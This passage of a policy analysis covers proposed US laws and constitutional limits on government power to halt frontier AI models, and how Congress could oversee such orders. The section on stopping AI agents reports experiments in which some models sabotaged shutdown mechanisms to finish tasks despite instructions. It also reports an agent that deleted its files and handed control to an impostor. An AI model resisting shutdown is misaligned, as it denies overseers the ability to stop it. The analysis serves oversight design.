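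The department has some advantages. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved hacking, and CISA defends civilian government networks and works with companies that run essential services such as electricity and water. It could help judge what would fail if a widely used model went offline, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses that depend on AI. The bill partly addresses this concern by having CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier model. The department also has weaker conflicts of interest than defence, energy or Commerce, because it does not promote the AI industry and buys less from it than the military does.

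CISA's limited technical skill is a weakness. It has no equivalent of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing centre, and it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It would depend heavily on the developer's account of an incident, and the developer could take up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it.

CISA has also been slow to write rules. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and told CISA to write the detailed rules. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 90 days for its first AI rules. Because the bill defines a covered incident, the secretary could probably issue an emergency order even if the rules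 were late.

CISA works with private companies mostly through voluntary cooperation, so the Kill Switch Act would greatly expand its legal power. The agency could issue subpoenas and inspect premises to confirm that a company had obeyed an order. But the checks on that power are weaker than in the FRONTIER Act, which gives the commerce secretary three days to send each order to Congress and requires final orders to be published. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline, and it doesn't require the orders to be published.

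### A new department

Sanders and Casar want a new federal regulator to set safety rules before advanced AI development continues. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

The strongest argument for a new department is its independence from the industry. It would have no AI programme to promote and no weapons to buy, so it would avoid the conflict of aims that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. But a department devoted to preventing harm might be too cautious. People would blame its officials for allowing a dangerous model, but few would notice the loss of a medicine that a blocked model might have helped to discover.

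The new department would also have the widest legal power, because it could supervise a model from training onwards. But it would start with little expertise and would have to recruit from CAISI, the national laboratories and the companies it regulated. An advisory board of AI experts would help but could not replace staff who can test models.

Departments take time to build. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, began work in early 2003, a few months after Congress created it, by absorbing 22 existing agencies. An AI department could absorb CAISI, but CAISI is small. The pause would protect the public from new models in the meantime, and it would give developers a reason to help the department open quickly. It would also give the President considerable control over the industry, since the President could lengthen the pause by leaving senior posts empty or shorten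 it by declaring a tiny department fully staffed.

The bill would put a Senate-confirmed cabinet secretary in charge, but the President could dismiss a secretary who refused to lift an order. The White House figures who shaped the June decision on Anthropic would therefore have as much influence over this department as over Commerce.

Critics also worry about foreign competition. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* warns that companies abroad might continue work that American law had forbidden, and that regulators would struggle to decide when a model became superintelligent. The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but the domestic pause would begin whether or not other countries agreed. A short pause might do American developers little harm, but they could lose much of their lead if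 the department took years to open.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the introduced bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January. As of 26 November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, so he will help set the chamber's agenda from January, when the bill may have to be reintroduced.

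The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to its science committee and its energy and commerce committee. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released a revised summary on 19 November that described a change in how the bill would treat state laws, but she had not published new text by 26 November. Anthropic's draft was still only a proposal.

The Sanders–Casar bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Sanders plans to revive it in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to make a pause its top priority, though the President could veto one.

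The draft from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar once seemed more likely to pass. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. According to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, it later stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions.

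## Fast intervention against checks on power

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act first and answer to a court weeks later. The better choice depends on how much damage would come from delaying a justified order or issuing a mistaken one.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting first

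If officials have to wait for a judge before stopping a model, the expected cost of the wait is roughly:

p × h × d

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, h is the harm done by each day of delay, and d is the number of days review adds.

If officials act first, the expected cost is roughly:

(1 − p) × q × c × w

In the formula, 1 − p is the chance that the danger is not real, q is the share of mistaken orders that prior review would have blocked, c is the daily cost of a mistaken order, and w is the number of days the order lasts. The formula includes q because a mistake that the judge would also have made costs about the same with or without prior review.

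In an example with invented numbers, officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model is helping attackers do $200 million of damage a day. A judge would need five days to decide, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × $200 million × 5, or $100 million. A mistaken shutdown would cost $20 million a day and last 20 days, slightly longer than the June order against Anthropic. A judge would block half of these mistakes, so the expected cost of acting first is 0.9 × 0.5 × $20 million × 20, or $180 million, and the officials should go to the judge. Acting first would be cheaper only if the chance that the model is helping attackers were above one in six.

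Mistaken orders can last much longer than 20 days. Judge Lin blocked one of the supply-chain designations against Anthropic 23 days after the defence department's formal letters. The Supreme Court took 55 days to end President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and about a year to strike down the emergency tariffs that President Trump began imposing in February 2025.

The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is often wrong for AI. If a developer plans to publish an AI model's weights on Thursday, a review does no harm if it ends on Wednesday but comes too late if it ends on Friday. With rare catastrophes, nobody can currently measure the probabilities well enough to know whether officials should act first or go to the judge. If a dangerous AI model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion a day.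 Waiting in the example would then cost $500 million, so officials should act first. If the daily chance were one in ten thousand, waiting would cost $50 million and they should go to the judge.

A mistaken order can also do damage that continues after the order ends. After the 2010 drilling moratorium, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, according to research that Perez cites.

The model fits political misuse even less well, because the formula only accounts for honest mistakes by officials. An official who wanted to punish a company might pick a case with almost no real danger, in which a judge would block almost any order. The cost of acting first in the example would then approach $400 million. That figure excludes the effect on other companies, which might start doing whatever officials asked. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes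 emergency power being used as leverage when Trump justified his tariffs by declaring emergencies over drugs and trade deficits, but in practice used the tariffs to pressure other countries on foreign policy.

### Restraining orders, groundings and bank closures

A temporary restraining order prevents harm until a judge can hear both sides fully. A federal judge can issue one within hours, and without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued that way expires within fourteen days unless the judge extends it for a similar period or the other side agrees to more time. In the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, the judge issued a restraining order on 9 March, a day after the government asked for one, and replaced it with a longer injunction on 26 March.

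Courts have used these orders against running software too. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and tell the infected machines to stop running the malicious program. Perez points out that a fast ruling does not help until investigators have found the right servers. The same problem arose in July 2026, when OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

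The FAA did not need a judge's approval to ground the 737 MAX after an Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. It had the legal power to act on the first day, so the delay came from its own judgement. The airlines could have asked an appeals court to review the order, but the order would normally have stayed in force during the review. The grounding lasted twenty months.

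Bank regulators act even faster, because frightened customers can empty a bank in a day or two. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Insured customers had access to their money by Monday. Courts review a closure after it happens. A bank with a national charter, for example, has thirty days to ask a court to remove the receiver who has taken it over.

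Aviation and banking regulators can act quickly partly because they already know the companies well. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, and examiners had inspected Silicon Valley Bank for years. An AI agency with the same legal power but no regular access to developers would have to start its investigation after the emergency had begun.

### Designs that ease the trade-off

Changing the procedure can reverse the answer in the invented example:

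| Arrangement | Cost of waiting for a judge | Cost of acting first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100 million | $180 million |
| Orders lapse after 7 days unless a judge extends them | $100 million | $63 million |
| A judge rules within 1 day | $20 million | $180 million |
| Both changes | $20 million | $63 million |
| A milder order halves the daily cost of a mistake | $100 million | $90 million |

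#### Short orders

American law already has orders that lapse unless someone reviews them. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise electronic surveillance of a suspected foreign spy without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Federal inspectors can halt a surface mine that puts the public in imminent danger. The operator can ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The order expires after thirty days unless the government holds a public hearing near the mine.

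An order that expires quickly puts the burden of going to court on the government. This would have mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic chose to negotiate and left it to a customer to sue. But officials could still issue one such order after another, as the Interior Department did with its second drilling moratorium. A law could prevent this by requiring new evidence for each order.

#### Emergency hearings

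The surveillance court always has a judge on duty who is used to handling secret evidence, and Congress could create a similar rota for AI cases. The government would also have to get its evidence to the judge quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

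The table does not account for how speed can weaken judicial review. A judge who has one day to consider a model's hacking ability may simply trust the government's experts, and would then block fewer mistakes. A technical adviser who worked for the court could help.

#### Two-agency consent

Requiring two agencies to agree should prevent some mistakes, especially if one of them tests models and has no role in promoting or buying them. But it also adds delay, and it offers limited protection against a President who wants to punish a company, because the heads of both agencies would usually answer to him.

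Another approach is to make stopping easier than continuing. In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run AI project, either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show it was safe before moving to the next stage. This suits a project the government owns, but if the same approach were applied to private companies, the more cautious of two agencies could shut down a business on its own.

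#### Written technical findings

A judge can't check an order that gives no reasons. In the section 3252 case, the written record let Judge Lin see that officials had not weighed milder measures. The June export letter gave Anthropic no technical details to dispute. Officials in an emergency may not have time to write a full assessment, but they could issue the order first and explain within a day or two what the model did, who tested it and what would make it safe. If the evidence were secret, the court and company lawyers with security clearances could still see it.

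#### Graduated orders

Regulators often have options short of a shutdown. In December 2023 the federal road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. California went further with Cruise, suspending its permits for driverless taxis after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian.

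An AI agency could similarly make a developer block one kind of request, slow the model down or restrict it to known customers. A mistaken order does less harm if it is mild, so officials can justify issuing milder orders on weaker evidence. But the last row of the table depends on the milder order removing the danger as well as a shutdown would. That would be doubtful for an AI agent that had already got around one set of restrictions.

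#### Compensation

If the government had to compensate developers for mistaken orders, officials would have a reason to be careful, and developers might be more willing to report problems. A fund could pay only when a court found that the order lacked a reasonable basis and when the company had been honest with the government, since paying for every order would reward companies that build dangerous models.

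Congress should decide before an emergency who will pay for an intervention. The energy department's 2025 order to keep a Michigan coal plant open led to litigation in several forums over whether the plant's customers or the whole region should bear the losses, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review.

### What the President can do without a new law

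The leading case on presidential power without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 decision on the seizure of steel mills. Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He considered the President's power uncertain when Congress has neither authorised nor opposed the action.

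A presidential order to halt a private training run would probably fall into the middle category today, where the President's authority is uncertain. Truman was in a weaker position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during labour disputes. An AI bill that lapses is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a rejection like that. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the Act with that clause, a President who used another route for that purpose would be in the weakest position.

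The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how the President can declare an emergency, but does not itself let him stop anything. A declaration makes available more than a hundred powers in other statutes, and the President must name the statutes he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner only through a joint resolution, which he can veto.

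#### The tariff ruling

One of those statutes is IEEPA, the basis of most American sanctions. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute. The Court said that when Congress grants tariff powers, it does so explicitly and with limits.

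Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, applies even to emergency statutes. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. That part of the opinion therefore has three votes and does not bind lower courts.

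The ruling left IEEPA's other powers in place, including the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President could therefore still try to cut off a developer's foreign customers, subject to IEEPA's protection for informational materials. Halting a domestic training run would be much harder to justify, because the threat must come largely from outside the United States and the order must concern such property. A government lawyer might point to a developer's foreign shareholders, but six justices have just rejected another broad reading of a few words in this statute.

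#### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President power over communications networks. If he proclaims a war or the threat of one, he can close facilities for "wire communication" or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. The term could cover internet cables. His power over radio also covers disasters and other national emergencies, as PolicyRisk's *War powers of President* summarises. During a war, he can order carriers to prioritise messages essential to national defence.

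JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that the law does not define war or national emergency in a way that constrains a President. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania worries that a President could use the priority power to degrade online platforms he considered hostile, or to slow the data centres behind them.

Section 706 might let a President disconnect a data centre during an AI-driven attack by a foreign state, if a court accepted that the centre's network links were facilities for wire communication. Disconnection would cut off outside users and any agents working over the internet. But a training run that needed no outside connection could continue, and the processors themselves probably do not count as communication facilities. A President who feared an accident in an American laboratory would also struggle to call it a threat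 of war.

### What the Constitution would require of a new law

A statute that let an agency stop AI development would solve the problem of presidential power, but it would still have to comply with the Bill of Rights.

#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes property. The Supreme Court's usual test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), is similar to the comparison at the start of this section. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure.

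The Supreme Court has allowed the government to act first in real emergencies if a hearing follows soon after. In 1981 it upheld the rules for halting surface mines, and in 1947 it upheld the seizure of a savings institution without a prior hearing. An AI stop order with similar deadlines for a hearing would probably survive a due process challenge. Mark and Scher think due process poses little risk to a system of advance approvals, but they advise regulators to specify exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already has approval would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one still applying.

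#### Property

The Fifth Amendment also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A temporary ban on using property usually does not count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Courts have long let governments forbid dangerous uses of property without compensating the owners. A developer would therefore probably receive no compensation for a short pause unless the statute required it.

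If the government confiscated the weights for its own use, it would probably have to pay for them, because courts treat trade secrets as property. It might also owe compensation if it collected a developer's secrets under a promise of confidentiality and then published them.

#### Speech

A stop order can affect the speech of both developers and users. Programmers use code to share ideas, and in the 1990s a federal judge agreed that an encryption researcher's software was protected speech. Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent. They expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, because it is the user's speech, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights. An order to shut down a popular model would take a writing tool away from millions of people, who might therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than the developer has over its weights.

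The government could answer that it was stopping the model because of what it could do, regardless of the opinions users wrote with it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it upheld a law that could have closed TikTok in the United States. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and the Court relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data. An official who issued an order overnight would not have comparable support.

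If a court treated an AI approval system as a licence to speak, it would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case. Any restraint before a judge ruled had to be brief. A stop order that lapsed unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it would meet most of these conditions.

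### Who should be able to interrupt AI agents

*The Law of Stop* argues that "kill switch" is a misleading name, because the law has to decide who may use the switch and on what evidence. Perez begins with escalators, which anyone may stop. In February 2026 a man got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People can also misuse a control that is open to everyone, and a British train operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

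AI agents are harder to stop because they have no single off switch. Perez identifies six places to intervene, often controlled by different companies: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If a developer stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere.

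An agent may also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to about 16% in more realistic tests, and Perez accepts that the experiments do not show how common it is in everyday use. But they support his conclusion that stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

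His solution is to separate the ability to stop an agent from the authority to order a stop. Every company that controls one of these points would have to be able to stop the agent there. The agency responsible for overseeing the system could then order cloud providers, companies that host models and services that connect agents to their tools to interrupt a specified activity, if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The companies would agree in advance on how to work together, because none could stop the whole system alone.

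Perez would limit this power by requiring the agency to give reasons for each order, identify the activity it covers, and state what must change before the activity can resume and who can confirm the change. Each order would expire soon unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Companies could get prompt review. An AI agent's own software would have no part in deciding whether a stop command was genuine. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave control of its systems to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

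He also proposes ways to reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone stops it. A bank could hold an agent's large transfers for a few hours, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. These measures lower the harm per day in the comparison, which gives a judge more time to decide.

Perez makes a good case for giving one agency the authority while many companies keep the means. He criticises the executive order of June 2026 for dividing AI security work among five officials without naming a leader. But he doesn't say which American agency should lead, and the emergency power he proposes covers only AI agents already acting in the world. An agency would need separate authority to halt an ordinary training run that had not yet produced a working agent.

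### The risk of favouritism

An official who can stop every AI developer could favour one company by stopping only its rivals. If the rivals were offline for a month, the company would gain customers and time, and it might return the favour with donations, contracts or obedience. The official may not need to issue an order if companies know that one is possible. In the extreme case, a President could use the power to choose which company builds the most capable AI, and then expect that company's help in staying in office.

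The June order shows why people worry about this. Rozenshtein called it a "standardless export letter" and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials said no other model was as capable, but nobody outside the government could check that.

Leaving the decision to companies also concentrates power. Perez observes that developers design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and influence what outsiders can examine, and that they lose money if a model stops. He found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no provision for halting a model that is already running. The public cannot vote out a chief executive who takes a risk for everyone. People inside the companies also doubt that each can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of frontier developers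 signed a statement calling for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development.

A chief executive can refuse to stop the company's own model but cannot shut down a competitor's, whereas a government can shut down all of them and also has police and an army. But an official's order can be challenged in court, while a company's decision to continue often cannot. The worry about favouritism is therefore a strong reason to limit the government's power, but it does not show that companies should decide alone.

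Banking law offers one way to limit favouritism. When a bank's equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, its regulator generally has ninety days to put it into receivership. The regulator can choose a different remedy only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why that remedy would work better. An AI law could similarly require officials to apply the same test to every comparable model and to get another agency's written agreement before exempting one.

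This would work less well for AI until testers had a measure as clear as a bank's equity. The threshold under the June executive order is classified, so a company that suspected favouritism could not compare its model with a rival's. A judge with access to both companies' test results could make that comparison in private.

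## How legislatures and the public can oversee intervention

Congress can oversee an intervention without waiting for a lawsuit. It decides what powers an agency has, funds them, and can question the officials who use them. Courts examine an intervention only when someone sues, and in June 2026 the government lifted its order against Anthropic before any judge had ruled on it.

### What Congress can do, and when

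Before an intervention, Congress sets in law what an agency may stop and on what evidence. It also sets the agency's budget, and an agency with little money can test few models, whatever its legal role. Congress can also leave a power in law but forbid spending on it. Since December 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to interfere with state medical cannabis laws. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that prosecutors could not spend money on cases against people who fully complied with those laws. A similar spending ban could prevent an agency from enforcing orders to stop AI development.

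During an intervention, Congress mainly needs to know what is happening. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to send Congress each order within three days. Committees could then question officials in closed hearings, where witnesses can discuss secret tests. Frontier developers already brief Congress in closed sessions. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to the staff of a House committee about their newest models and the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

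Afterwards, Congress can hold public hearings and ask GAO, its audit office, to check whether the agency followed the law. It can also put an expiry date on the agency's power, so that officials have to justify renewing it. But Congress often renews expiring powers in a hurry, with little review, so the law should make the agency publish its record well before the deadline.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

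Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, along with a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of either chamber's seats. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the defence department's atomic work. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. Its members often served for many years and its staff had access to nuclear secrets, so the committee could challenge the commission's experts on technical matters.

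That expertise was useful in 1960, when committee members toured NATO bases in Europe. They found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, in one case guarded by a lone young American sentry. The committee's report to President Kennedy helped persuade him in 1962 to order coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe.

The duty to inform the committee was harder to enforce when the commission wanted to withhold information. In 1956 its safety advisers said they had too little evidence to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway, and offered the joint committee the advisers' report only if members kept it confidential. Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisers a permanent legal role and making their reports on reactors public.

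The committee was also too close to the industry. Most of its members wanted the country to build reactors faster, and the 1957 law limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Because one committee controlled the subject, critics of nuclear power had few other places in Congress to take their concerns. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

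A committee on AI could attract enthusiasts in the same way. Congress could limit how long members serve, or let a second committee question the same agency. Solender reported that Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. Select committees can usually investigate but not send bills to the floor, so Lieu's committee would be weaker than the joint committee unless the House gave it that power.

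### Briefings for a small group

Intelligence law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, the same words used in the Atomic Energy Act. This includes significant activities that agencies are still planning. The President must approve any covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) in writing and must normally tell the committees before it begins.

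In extraordinary circumstances the President may notify only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The President must give reasons for restricting the notice, and after 180 days must either inform the full committees or explain why the notice is still restricted.

Presidents have sometimes told nobody in Congress about covert operations. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA not to notify the intelligence committees. Members of Congress learned of the sales from the press that November.

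Even legislators who receive a briefing may be unable to use it. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on an NSA programme that monitored communications without court orders. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff. The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005.

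A member in Rockefeller's position can object in private or try to cut the programme's funding, but cannot tell most colleagues why. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, though their own chamber can still punish them for revealing secrets.

Officials could not hide an order that removed a popular AI model from sale, so they would have little reason to tell only eight members of Congress about it. An order to pause an unreleased model, however, could stay secret for months. Congress could require the agency to brief whole committees within days and let technical staff with security clearances attend. It could also require the agency to include the developer's reply in the briefing, since members who hear only the agency's account would struggle to find its mistakes.

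A committee's oversight also depends on its chair. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of planned investigations, records a complaint from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Himes objected that the committee's Republican chairman had kept it out of interviews with the chief executive and top lawyer of the AI chipmaker Nvidia about how the company's products reached China. He said the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it especially well placed to ask the questions.

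### Why one chamber cannot cancel an order

Congress used to give an official a power but let one chamber cancel particular decisions by a vote. This let it overrule an agency quickly, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge let him remain. In December 1975 the House voted to reverse that decision, using a power in immigration law that required neither a Senate vote nor the President's signature. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional. To change someone's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and send it to the President to sign or veto. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would undermine similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes.

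Congress therefore could not let the House alone cancel an AI stop order. Both chambers would have to pass a measure, which the President could veto to protect an order he supported. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

An expiry date avoids this problem. If an AI law says that a stop order ends after 90 days unless Congress approves an extension, the order's supporters have to win the vote to keep it in force. But a divided Congress might let a justified order lapse. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote on each extension before the deadline, or by leaving extensions to a court and applying expiry dates only to the agency's power as a whole.

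Congress can also require an agency to report a planned action and wait before carrying it out, which *Chadha* allows. This would suit a new licensing rule better than an emergency order.

### How committees shape the choice of agency

The House and Senate send each bill to the committees responsible for its subject, so a sponsor who names an agency also influences which members will control the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill name different agencies, so the House sent them to different committees.

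Some sponsors have an advantage because they sit on the committees that received their bills. Jay Obernolte sits on both the science committee and the energy and commerce committee, which both received the FRONTIER Act. Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari sit on the Oversight Committee, which received their bill for a new department. But Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal do not sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which received their energy department bill.

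Committees tend to favour agencies they already supervise, which may hinder the energy department bill. The choice of committee also affects how easily Congress can correct a mistake. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, so each year the armed services committees could revise a power held by the defence department. The Commerce Department has no equivalent annual bill.

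Oversight by many committees can be as weak as oversight by one. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. An AI agency in that department would spend much of its time preparing testimony, and no single committee would feel responsible for understanding its work.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an Associated Press estimate that gave them about 255 of the 435 House seats. *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that they will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them, after the last race was called in Alaska on 17 November.

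Democrats will chair every committee from 3 January. The chairs are not yet official, but Maria Cantwell is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), her AI plan calls for enforceable safety standards written by the Commerce Department's standards institute, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. She may therefore have little reason to advance the two bills before her committee that would put the energy department or a new department in charge.

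In the House, Frank Pallone is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, has promised "vigorous oversight" of the defence department, including "sweetheart deals and favoritism" (OPB, *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee (CBS News, *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027*, 2026), which oversees the export powers that Commerce used against Anthropic.

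The majority also gains the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. In August 2026 Casar and other House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but they needed the Republican Speaker to arrange it, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee generally needs the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote, while the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can act alone after giving notice, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Committees can change these rules in January.

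The new Democratic majority will also make House hearings harder for hostile witnesses. Committees usually reflect the balance of parties in the chamber, so National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that Democrats will heavily outnumber Republicans on the main investigating committees.

House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Developers can currently ignore that request. From January, a committee could subpoena a developer's records of a particular incident, but only a new law could require developers to report every future incident.

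Officials may resist subpoenas more successfully than companies can. A company cannot claim executive privilege, the President's right to keep some advice secret, and it has customers and investors to reassure. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials who defy Congress, and lawsuits to enforce subpoenas are slow. The House subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

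New laws will still need Republican votes. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives. Democrats could attach an AI measure to a spending or defence bill that the President is reluctant to veto, but they disagree among themselves about what the measure should contain.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

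State laws give the public another way to learn about dangerous models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. California allows 15 days in less urgent cases. National Law Review lists Illinois as another state whose AI laws companies will have to keep following.

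California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control. The state also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, beginning in 2027. Neither reporting law lets officials order a developer to stop, and the main penalty under both is a fine.

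The pre-emption dispute is over whether federal law should override these state rules. Developers would prefer one national standard to deadlines and definitions that vary by state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

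The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lori Trahan's revised summary describes overriding only weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in place. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further than federal law.

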